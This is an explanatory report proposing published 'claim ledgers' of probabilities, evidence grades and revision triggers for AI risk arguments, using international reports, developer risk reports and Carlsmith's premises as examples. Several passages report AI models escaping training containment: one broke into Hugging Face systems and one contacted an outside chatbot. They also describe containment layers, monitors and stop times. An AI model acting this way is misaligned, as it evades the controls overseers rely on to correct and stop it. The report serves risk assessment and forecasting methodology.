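# Publishing AI risk arguments as graded claims with stated conditions for revision

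## What a claim ledger is and what it is meant to do

A claim ledger is a published table of the separate claims that make up an argument. For each claim, the author lists the probability that it is true, a grade for the evidence behind it, and the observations that would change either one. The author also keeps a dated record of every change. This report covers ledgers for arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), such as the argument that AI systems will have some ability by some year or that they could do some kind of serious harm.

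Analyses of this kind mostly appear as essays and long reports. Readers usually learn what the author concludes and roughly how worried the author is, but it is much harder to tell which step contributes most of the uncertainty or what news should change the author's mind. A ledger is meant to record that information where anyone can find it, including the author, who may misremember a year later how sure he or she was.

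The ledger is a proposal. Its parts come from older practices in intelligence analysis, medicine and philanthropy, and there is no established standard for combining them.

### An illustrative ledger

Suppose an author argues that AI systems will carry out AI research without human direction by the end of 2028. The example and its numbers are illustrative. "Agents" are AI systems that work through long tasks on their own. All three claims share the 2028 deadline.

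| Claim (illustrative) | Probability | Evidence grade | Revision triggers | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Agents can do a research project's engineering unaided | 0.95 | Moderate | | December 2026: first entry |
| B. Given A, agents can devise methods as good as those of human researchers on questions new to them | 0.60 | Low | | December 2026: first entry |
| C. Given A and B, developers let agents run research undirected | 0.50 | Very low | | December 2026: first entry |

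"Given A" means that the author supposes A is true and then asks how probable B is. The conclusion needs all three claims, so its probability is the product 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.285. An essay might have given only the 0.285. The table lets a critic who expects developers to keep people in charge accept the figures for A and B, lower C to 0.20, and get 0.114.

The wording of a claim matters as much as the probability assigned to it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) breaks a scientific claim into a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary where it applies, and a status such as "possible" or "demonstrated". The same hypothesis can therefore appear in very different claims. Claim B, for example, would warrant a much higher probability if it required only that agents propose methods worth testing.

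The evidence grade rates the evidence for a claim and is not a second probability. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies bearing on whether developers could lose control of AI systems, and judged the danger "weakly plausible". They added that the label describes the strength and direction of the evidence and does not mean the danger is unlikely. Likewise, "very low" in row C describes the evidence and is not a forecast.

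The trigger column is still empty because writing a trigger takes more work than assigning a number. The author has to name an observation in advance, with a threshold and a date. The last column looks trivial on the day of publication but becomes useful later if the author keeps the old entries. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), a paper about tools for examining the inner workings of AI models, describes a ledger that keeps old entries for experimental results. One effect first measured at +0.82 stays in the ledger beside the −0.28 that replaced it, so that nobody can put the old figure back into a draft as a finding.

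### Where the parts come from

ICD 203, the *Analytic Standards* (2015) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts at United States intelligence agencies to state how likely an event is, how sound the basis for that judgment is, and how their judgments differ from earlier ones. The illustrative ledger's four labels for a body of evidence (high, moderate, low and very low) come from the GRADE system used in medicine.

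The practice of telling readers how sure you are, and why, owes much to a small group of research funders. Karnofsky (2014), in *Challenges of Transparency*, recalled that the founders of the charity evaluator GiveWell had wondered why large foundations wrote so little about the reasoning behind their grants. GiveWell's offshoot Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, turned the practice into written advice. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Reasoning Transparency*, started from the question readers bring to any analysis: "How should I update my view in response to this?" He advised writers to open with a summary, mark the most important considerations, and indicate for each major claim how confident they are and what support they have.

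Weak support is acceptable as long as the author is open about it. Muehlhauser's list of kinds of support runs from careful examination of studies to "a general intuition you have about how the world works". In one of his examples, Open Philanthropy estimated the chance that AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution would arrive within 20 years. It put the chance at 10% or more with "moderate robustness" and at 1% or more with "high robustness", which is already most of a ledger row. Muehlhauser also says readers want to know what could change the author's mind, but his guide contains no thresholds, dates or commitment to come back and revise.

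GiveWell's review of one malaria charity had 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thought that level of documentation "probably more costly than it's worth for most analysts". Open Philanthropy's *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* similarly argued that near-complete explanation suits an organization whose product is public recommendations, but not a funder whose main job is to give well. Reasoning transparency spread anyway. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good, a member who reposted Muehlhauser's guide called reasoning transparency a key value of the movement.

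Recent AI papers describe similar devices but differ on what goes in them. *ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) already uses the name "claim ledger" for a register of what an AI-assisted paper may assert. It gives each claim a status, such as planned, admitted, blocked or contradicted, but no probability. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, also uses statuses (supported, refuted, unresolved, not applicable), but it requires evaluators to fix the highest failure rate they will accept before they run a test. Otherwise, they could pick whichever limit the trials happened to support. At 95% confidence, it takes 29 trials without a failure to support a limit of 10%, and 2,995 to support a limit of 0.1%.

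A safety case is less closely related to a claim ledger. It is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in some respect, and developers and regulators are considering it as a form of assurance. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the top claim is often a yes-or-no statement, which authors often cannot make with certainty. A ledger's author can instead give a probability, such as 0.285, without turning it into a yes or no.

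### Probability, odds and scores

The 0.60 on claim B must describe the author's degree of belief, because 2028 will happen only once and can't supply a frequency. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, show how a choice between bets can measure that belief. Suppose the author can choose between a prize if claim B comes true and the same prize for drawing a red marble from an urn of 100. If the author has no preference when 60 of the marbles are red, the author's probability is 0.60.

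Confidence describes how strong the basis for a probability is, which the probability itself does not show. Someone who has examined a fair coin has an excellent basis for giving heads a 50% chance. An analyst who has never looked at an election might also give a candidate 50%, for lack of any reason to favor either side. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2018), note that the same election forecast could also come from a rigorous study showing an even race. A single good poll might move the uninformed forecast a long way and the informed one hardly at all. In their earlier article, they argue that statements of confidence are most useful when they describe how far a probability might shift with new information.

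How far it should shift is a matter of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 0.60 becomes 0.60/0.40, or 1.5 to 1. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable that observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Updating is then one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a laboratory sets agents a hard research question, and the author thinks they would succeed with probability 0.50 if claim B is true and 0.25 if it is false. Success would have a likelihood ratio of 2, so it would double the odds on B to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. If the probabilities of A and C did not change, the probability of the conclusion would rise from 0.285 to about 0.356. Failure would have probability 0.50 if B is true and 0.75 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of two thirds.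 It would lower the odds on B to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.50.

The same likelihood ratio of 2 would move a nearly certain claim much less, taking claim A from 0.95 only to about 0.97, so percentage points alone are a poor guide to whether someone has overreacted. A test that could raise a probability must also be able to lower it. Before the test, the author's overall probability of success is 0.40 (0.60 × 0.50 plus 0.40 × 0.25). B would move to 0.75 after a success and 0.50 after a failure, and the average weighted by the chance of each result is 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.60, where B began. An author who expects next year's news to raise B on average should therefore have raised it already.

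The probabilities can be judged only once it is known which claims came true. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims come true. If an author gives 0.60 to a hundred claims and about sixty prove true, the author is well calibrated at that level. A ledger of three claims is too small to establish this. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because someone who gives 0.50 to every claim in a set where half come true is perfectly calibrated but does not help readers tell the true claims from the false ones.

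*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed what is now called the Brier score. In its most common form, this is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.60 scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 if the claim proves true and 0.36 if it proves false, while 0.50 scores 0.25 either way. Authors who overstate their confidence worsen their expected score. An author who believes 0.60 can expect a score of 0.24 by writing 0.60, but 0.33 by writing 0.90 to sound decisive.

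### Two hypotheses about what ledgers do

An author can do all of this arithmetic in private. The case for publishing a ledger depends on the claim that people who write or read arguments in this form will revise their beliefs better than they otherwise would.

If ledgers improve updating, authors and readers should revise their confidence sooner after relevant evidence appears and by amounts closer to what it warrants, whether that evidence supports or weakens a claim. Fixing a threshold in advance could help by leaving less room to explain away an awkward result. Separating the claims could help by letting strong engineering results from agents raise confidence in claim A without also raising it in claim C.

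The rival hypothesis is that ledgers mainly make an argument look rigorous, because decimals and grades look careful. An author can add a table to a finished essay in an afternoon, choose revision conditions that will never be met, and gain credibility without having thought any differently. If this hypothesis is right, more authors should adopt ledgers without their judgments changing.

The nearest current proposal in AI safety offers support for both suspicions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out a code of research practice that includes a "living uncertainty register" and conditions under which people should revise their reliance on a result. Navaie scored eight influential papers on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) against the code, and all eight got zero for structured accounting of uncertainty. In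 a separate sample of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in prose. The samples are small and one person did most of the assessment, but they suggest that caveats are common and registers are rare. Navaie hopes that journals and laboratories will adopt the code as "a visible badge of rigor", but warns that such a practice can continue in form while losing its substance. The proposed safeguards include random audits and a lottery that selects claims for independent checking. Nobody has yet compared adopters with a control group, and Navaie calls the code "not a validated intervention".

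Xia and Wang ran an experiment with their own kind of ledger. They gave AI agents 16 research tasks, three times each, and compared their full protocol with an ordinary unstructured prompt. The share of unsupported claims in the agents' reports was 8.4 percentage points lower with the protocol, a 63% reduction, though the task-by-task difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). A bigger problem is that a script counted a claim as supported if it came with a trace to some evidence, which the protocol requires agents to supply. The protocol changed what the agents wrote down, but the experiment did not test whether it made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

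The most telling test would be to have similar people judge the same evidence with and without a ledger, and then score their probabilities against what happened. Authors and readers would need separate tests, because writing a trigger might discipline an author even if no reader looks at it. Counting how many authors publish ledgers will not settle the matter, since both hypotheses allow for wide adoption. Counting revisions is not much better, because an author who revises every week may be reacting to noise, while one who leaves a claim alone for a year may be right to if no relevant evidence appeared.

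## What public AI risk documents state now

A document most needs a ledger when people will act on its uncertain claims and new evidence will arrive while they can still change their plans. Many public documents on AI risk meet both conditions, and some already contain parts of a ledger.

Four recent documents make a fair sample. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the first assessment by a 40-member panel that the General Assembly set up in 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a Risk Report in February 2026 on the catastrophic dangers of its own systems. METR, an outside research group that tests AI models, assessed one part of that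 report in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published the fourth document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November 2026. It covers the safeguards the company uses between training a model and releasing it. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes those safeguards stage by stage.

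Some individual authors have been more specific than any of these institutions. Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI gives each premise a probability, and the scenario *AI 2027* gives dates for its predictions.

The table compares the four documents with the parts of a ledger. Its first two rows describe the summaries and introductory chapters, which busy officials are most likely to read.

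| Document | Separate claims | Probability | Evidence grade | Revision triggers | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Yes, by risk | Words such as "likely" and "plausible" | No scale; evidence base "uneven" | None; evidence gaps instead | List of developments since the 2025 edition |
| United Nations panel, July 2026 | Yes, as lettered findings | Words such as "may" and "soon" | No scale | None | Promise of updates through the year |
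| Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes, by category of risk | "Very low" for automated research | METR's verdict on one section | New reports at times set by company policy | Successive reports and two versions of METR's review |
| OpenAI, November 2026, as summarized by 日本時事新聞 | Yes, by stage and safeguard | A safety review that a model must pass | A standard that the evidence must meet | Action thresholds: halt training or withhold release | Published incident reports |

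### The two international reports

Bengio and colleagues sort the dangers of AI into eight risks and give each a short paragraph in their summary, so the claims are easy to tell apart. The evidence for them is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues describe it as "uneven", with robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity weaknesses, but a reliance on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for the dangers of future systems. This is a rough two-level grading, but it applies to groups of risks, so readers have to work out which level applies to a particular sentence. Neither the summary nor the introduction defines a scale for evidence or for probability.

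The International AI Safety Report has no probability scale, and its outlook for 2030 calls it "plausible" that progress will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Only one of these can happen, and "plausible" fits all three whether each is given a probability of one in three or dramatic acceleration is given only 0.05. A government deciding whether to prepare for dramatic acceleration would want to know which probability was meant. The 2026 edition does add forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, presents as a way to show policymakers the range of outcomes.

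Each section of the report also lists evidence gaps, which show researchers what to look for. To turn a gap into a revision trigger, the report would also have to state how its assessment would change if researchers found that evidence.

The document defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Drawing on evidence published before December 2025, it states, "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks." This claim would have benefited from a stated condition for revision, because events have already tested it. In July 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

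The wording of the February sentence doesn't settle whether this incident overturned it. One reader could say it did, because a model escaped its developer's containment and entered another company's systems. Another could say it didn't, because OpenAI's staff were still able to respond. A trigger for revision, written in February, would have settled whether a break-out of this kind counted, before anyone had a stake in the answer.

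The United Nations panel is more explicit about revision. Its members write that in such a fast-moving field "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision", and they plan to publish thematic briefs as developments arise. This commitment to revise the document is useful, but the members do not state what observations would change any of their findings.

One of the panel's forecasts would be very hard to prove wrong. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that rate continues, the panel writes, agents "will soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks". If agents fall short, the panel can reply that the rate did not continue. Nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the rate will continue, and the panel gives no probability for that.

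"Soon" is also vague, since it could mean anything from nine months to two and a half years even if the trend holds exactly. Suppose agents start from tasks that take a programmer one eight-hour day. Reaching tasks that take a 40-hour week requires log₂(5), or about 2.3, doublings, and reaching tasks that take four such weeks requires log₂(20), or about 4.3. At four to seven months per doubling, agents would reach week-long tasks in roughly 9 to 16 months and four-week tasks in 17 to 30.

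### Developers' risk reports

A developer's risk report is a better candidate for a ledger than either international survey because it has one accountable author, who also decides whether to train or release the model. Anthropic's February report was the first under version 3 of its scaling policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of more capable models. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on when the reports must appear, what they must contain, what the company may redact, and how outside reviewers get access.

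METR reviewed the section on automated research and development, which is also the subject of claims A to C in the illustrative ledger. According to METR, Anthropic argues that there is very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any domain. METR's reviewers, who had seen some non-public material, did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion".

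This disagreement is about the evidence, so it would go in the evidence column of a ledger. A reader who knows only that an outside group criticized the report could easily miss that METR's verdict does not by itself mean the risk is high.

"Very low" is also a vague way to describe the probability of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, a probability of 1 in 100 means 10,000 expected deaths, and a probability of 1 in 100,000 means 10. Someone could reasonably call either probability very low, yet the two might justify very different amounts of spending on safeguards.

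METR kept a better record of its changes than most authors do, publishing both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix on the differences between them. METR (2026) explained that the update anticipated changes Anthropic was expected to make to the public report. METR promised a further review if the final changes "materially affect our opinions". That promise works as a revision trigger, although it lacks a threshold and a date.

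Anthropic keeps a dated log too, but it records changes to policy. In an entry for April 2026, for instance, the company reports that it had achieved two of its safety goals and replaced one of them with more detailed ones. Readers have to compare successive Risk Reports to find out whether Anthropic has become more or less worried about a particular danger. The next report came out in August. It goes through each type of risk and the relevant models, then gives capabilities, behavior, safeguards and an overall level of risk, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Because the layout is so regular, Anthropic could add a column for the previous report's risk level with very little work.

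### Safety cases

A safety case already has much of a ledger's structure. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires a safety case to show, from evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. The claim is what the developer wants to establish, such as "this model will not cause serious harm through the internet during training". The evidence consists of test results, design documents and incident logs. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, and it usually splits the claim into smaller ones. Readers need the argument to tell which test results matter.

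In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls safety cases of the standard expected in aviation or nuclear power an "aspirational north star" and does not yet claim to have them. It also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward.

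The November document contains enough detail to sketch part of such a case. As 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI isolates models in training from the internet with three layers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine, and a boundary around the whole computing cluster. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break through these layers. Monitors watch what the models do, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

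On September 20, 2026, an agent in training found a flaw in this containment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. The incident is evidence against the claim that the barriers hold and for the claim that monitors detect when the barriers fail. The 35-second figure starts from the order to stop, so it leaves out most of the time it took to stop the job. OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically when monitors detect internet contact.

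Putting probabilities on the smaller claims would show how much an incident like this matters to the whole case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gives a probability of 0.10 to a model reaching the internet during a year of training, 0.05 to staff then stopping it too late, and 0.20 to serious harm if they do. The risk is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, so the case passes if the developer will accept up to 0.01. After an escape, the developer might raise the first figure to 0.50, which brings the risk to 0.005 and still passes. If the slow response also leads it to raise the second figure to 0.20, the risk becomes 0.02 and the case fails. A single verdict of "safe enough" would not have shown that the delay in stopping the job pushed the risk over the limit.

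"Safe enough" also merges two judgments that different people may need to make: how probable the harm is and how much risk is acceptable. A ledger lets a critic accept a developer's estimate of 0.001 but reject its limit of 0.01.

Under its action thresholds, OpenAI can halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. Outsiders could see from the pause that the company took the problem seriously, but not by how much its estimate of the danger had changed.

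### Four sentences as ledger entries

The next table turns one statement from each document into a ledger entry. The thresholds, probabilities and grades are illustrative, and the organizations concerned might reject them. Each entry's record of changes would begin on the document's publication date.

| Original statement | Ledger claim (illustrative) | Probability | Evidence grade | Revision trigger |
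|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues: current systems lack the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks | Through December 31, 2026, no AI system is able to keep running for seven days against its developer's efforts to stop it | 0.95 | Low | A model escapes containment and enters another organization's systems by December 31, 2026: lower to 0.85 |
| United Nations panel: agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks | By July 31, 2027, an agent completes at least half of a set of software tasks that each take experienced programmers 40 hours | 0.80 | Low | By January 31, 2027, the length of task that agents can complete has grown by less than half since July 2026: lower to 0.50 |
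| Anthropic, as described by METR: catastrophic risk from automated research is very low | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models do not cause 1,000 or more deaths by automating research before March 1, 2027 | 0.999 | Low | By August 31, 2026, outside testers find that one of these models completes over a tenth of a set of month-long research projects unaided: lower to 0.99 |
| OpenAI, as described by 日本時事新聞: a central system stops model output within 35 seconds of an order | In 100 unannounced drills during 2027, the system stops output within 35 seconds at least 99 times | 0.90 | Low | One drill takes longer than 35 seconds by June 30, 2027: lower to 0.60 |

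The first trigger is easy to write now because the July break-out has already happened. It would have been harder to write in February, when that would have meant imagining such an incident and deciding how much it should count.

Seven days of resistance is easier to check than "no clear path to regaining control", but it is a different claim, because a system that copied itself widely on the first day could be beyond recovery long before the seventh. An author who rewrites a sentence this way should keep the original beside the entry, so that readers can object to the new wording as well as to the number.

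### Reasons to keep some documents as prose

Officials often want one message that they can repeat to a minister, and a table of probabilities can make that harder. Opponents can also quote its figures out of context. An author can address the first problem by opening with a plain conclusion and putting the table in an annex. The second problem has no complete solution, although opponents can quote vague sentences selectively too.

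Consensus drafting is a more serious obstacle, because a probability is somebody's degree of belief. Bengio and colleagues state that their report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any particular writer or adviser, and the United Nations panel writes that no member has to endorse every point. It is therefore unclear whose probability either document would contain. Averaging the members' probabilities would not fix this, because the average could be a figure that no member believes. If 30 of the panel's 40 members gave a claim 0.90 and the other 10 gave it 0.30, the average would be 0.75.

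The panel could instead publish the spread of its members' probabilities. Its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, and "30 members gave 0.90 and 10 gave 0.30" does this better than a sentence that all 40 can accept. A panel that drafts by consensus can also use a fixed scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has long tied words such as "likely" to stated ranges of probability, and it uses them even in its summaries for policymakers, which governments approve line by line.

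Some evidence has to stay private because details of a model's dangerous abilities or a developer's security could help an attacker. Anthropic redacted an entire appendix of its February report. A developer can still publish the claim, its probability and its grade, and let outside reviewers check them against the private material, much as METR did. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organizations would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

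Readers then have to trust the reviewers, and somebody has to ask for the review. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in overseeing the company, has had the power to request one. Mowshowitz noted that it had not requested one for the August report and thought it should at least do so next time.

The last objection is that experts could spend months arguing over exact probabilities for the hundreds of claims in a large survey, but most of those claims don't need a ledger. For example, the claim that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 is a count and needs only a citation. Bengio and colleagues could begin with one row for each of their eight risks and update the rows when they revise the report each year. A group that will disband on publication should probably stay with prose, because nobody would be left to check the triggers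 and readers might mistake an old probability for a current one.

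## Splitting an argument into claims

An author can find the claims to list in a ledger by working backward from the conclusion, which has to be a sentence that could turn out false by a stated date. The author then lists what must be true for the conclusion to hold, and tests each item by supposing it is false. If the conclusion could still come true, the item is not a requirement, and multiplying by its probability would understate the conclusion's probability.

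Claim B in the illustrative ledger, that agents can devise methods as good as those of human researchers, comes close to failing this test. A developer might let agents run research undirected even if their ideas were worse, because they cost less. One way to fix this is to specify in the conclusion that the agents' research must match that of human researchers. The conclusion then requires B, and the total of 0.285 remains valid.

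The other repair is to keep the looser conclusion and add a separate row for the cheap agents. Suppose the author thinks there is a 0.10 probability that developers would still let agents run research undirected if A is true and B is false. That route's probability is 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.038. The two routes can't both happen, because B is true on one and false on the other, so the author can add their probabilities to get 0.285 + 0.038 = 0.323.

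### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the argument behind the fear that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 into six premises. He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The last premise is that the loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically lowers how good humanity's future can be.

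Open Philanthropy used its *Alignment report reviewer questions* to ask invited reviewers for their own rough probability on each premise. The twelve whose figures are public gave overall probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%. In 2023 the company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with the superforecasters' medians and the figures of two reviewers. One is Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave the highest overall probability among those who answered every question, and the other is the most skeptical of the twelve.

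| Premise (each supposes the ones above it) | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Most skeptical reviewer | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can afford to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand the uses of power | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Developers have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power improperly are much harder to build than ones that would but still look worth deploying | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
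| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability stated | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's overall probability is more than three million times that of the most skeptical reviewer, yet they nearly agree on premise 1 and agree exactly on premise 6. Most of their disagreement is in premises 3 and 5, where their figures differ by factors of 750 and 190. Someone who saw only the two totals might have guessed that they disagreed about how fast AI would advance. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith on the first three premises and much less worried on the last three.

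In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall probability to more than 10%. The note he added to the report gives the new total without new figures for the premises. He could have brought the product to about 10% by doubling premise 3 to 80%, if safe systems now looked harder to build, or by doubling premise 5, if humanity now looked less able to recover from a failure. If he had published a dated entry for each premise, readers could have seen which estimates had changed.

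Carlsmith also warned against relying on the 5%. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

This argument can be split into claims other than Carlsmith's six premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses a different set, including the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. Because the two sets differ, the paper includes a table matching its claims to Carlsmith's. An author who wants readers to compare probabilities with an existing ledger should therefore reuse that ledger's claims where possible.

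### Wording a claim so that people can check it

Two people who disagree about a claim's probability should still be able to agree, once the deadline passes, on whether it came true. Carlsmith's fourth premise partly meets this standard by setting a threshold of $1 trillion in damage. Other premises use phrases such as "strong incentives" and "much harder", which leave much more room for disagreement. Carlsmith admits that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, and Open Philanthropy warned the reviewers that they would be judging "imprecisely operationalized claims".

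The vagueness affected the answers. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness", part of premise 1, could mean two things. One reviewer may have misread premise 6, since their probability for it was far below everyone else's.

Premise 6 also raises a largely ethical question, whether a future under AI control would be a catastrophe, that neither better wording nor any observation in 2070 can settle. The superforecasters' 40% and Carlsmith's 95% may reflect different values more than different expectations. A ledger's author could end the chain at premise 5 and state the value judgment separately, so readers can apply their own.

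*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* divides a claim into four parts, which make a good checklist for rewriting. In its example, an AI system proposes a biological mechanism, which a researcher could report as a testable candidate, a mechanism with support in particular cell lines, a general principle of disease, or a clinically validated therapy. Each version needs much more evidence than the one before. The next table applies the checklist to claim B.

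| Part | Claim B as first written | Claim B rewritten (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Agents can devise research methods | Agents can devise methods for training AI models |
| Strength | As good as those of human researchers | At least as large an improvement as the human method on 10 of 20 questions |
| Boundary | Questions new to the agents | Questions whose human answers were unpublished when the agents' training ended, with 30 days and the human team's computing budget |
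| Status | Possible, with no test named | Demonstrated in a test by an outside group, with results published by December 31, 2028 |

The rewritten claim is easier to check but less probable, because agents might have the ability without anyone running the test. The author must either lower the 0.60 or say in advance that the row will count as unresolved if no group runs the test. Carlsmith similarly says that overly precise versions of his own premises can leave out scenarios he meant to include.

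*The Calibration Turn* also pairs each claim with a stronger statement that the evidence does not support. For claim B, that statement could be "agents can decide which research questions are worth asking". This helps because readers see the title and chart as well as the claim itself. An author could word all three rows carefully and still publish them under the title "AI will run its own research by 2028", which few readers would take to mean a probability of 0.285.

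### Saying which claims depend on which

Multiplying the rows gives the right total only if each probability after the first is conditional:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The 0.50 in row C is the probability that developers let agents run research undirected if A and B are both true. The overall probability must also account for futures in which A or B is false. If the probability is 0.10 when A is true and B is false, and zero when A is false, the overall probability is the 0.323 from the two routes above. A journalist who reported row C as "a 50% chance" would overstate the author's forecast by more than half.

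The reverse mistake is harder to spot. Suppose the author forgets the condition and enters C's overall probability, 0.323, in row C. The product becomes 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.323 = 0.184, about a third lower than it should be, because the author has counted the doubt about B twice, in row B and again in row C. Writing "given A and B" in row C, as in the illustrative ledger, makes both mistakes less likely.

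Adding steps can cause the same problem. A critic might add claim D, "no government stops them", at 0.80, which lowers the total from 0.285 to 0.228. But if C is true, developers are already letting agents run research undirected, so no government has stopped them, and the probability of D given A, B and C is 1.

The critic could split C instead. If the probability that no government intervenes is 0.80, then the probability that developers go ahead given no intervention must be 0.625, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. The total stays at 0.285. If the author leaves the second figure at 0.50 out of habit, the total falls to 0.228 without any new evidence.

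### Why long chains can give totals that are too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, called this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave each a probability of 50%, which multiplies to about 1.6%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% would have left him a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

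Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages by picturing the Trump of 2015, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already won the early contests. Assuming that the earlier steps happened is hard even for people who know they should, because they update less on a surprise they imagine than on one they see. People also avoid extreme probabilities, so a longer list of steps almost always gives a lower product. If the overall probability should be 0.90, an author would have to give each of 24 steps 0.996. Giving each step 0.95, which already sounds confident, produces 0.29.

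Yudkowsky's other target was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied on his blog, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), that all his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other likely route to revival. He conceded that his first version had so many rows for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. He also noted that businesses routinely multiply steps to estimate how many people will become customers, and he asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy.

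Kaufman was right that two examples are too few to show that the method usually fails. But the arithmetic about reluctance to give extreme probabilities still holds, so authors need a way to check their own chains. Carlsmith tried restating his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He thought this was a weak check because he had become used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also noted that a short list can hide how many things have to happen.

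A better check is to estimate the conclusion directly and compare it with the product. The last two rows of the table of Carlsmith's premises show this comparison. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median for all six premises being true was 1%. Both direct estimates are higher than the products, as we would expect if Yudkowsky's argument is right. These are not clean tests, because Kokotajlo may have included routes outside the six premises in his 65%, and multiplying a group's medians need not give the median of its members' products.

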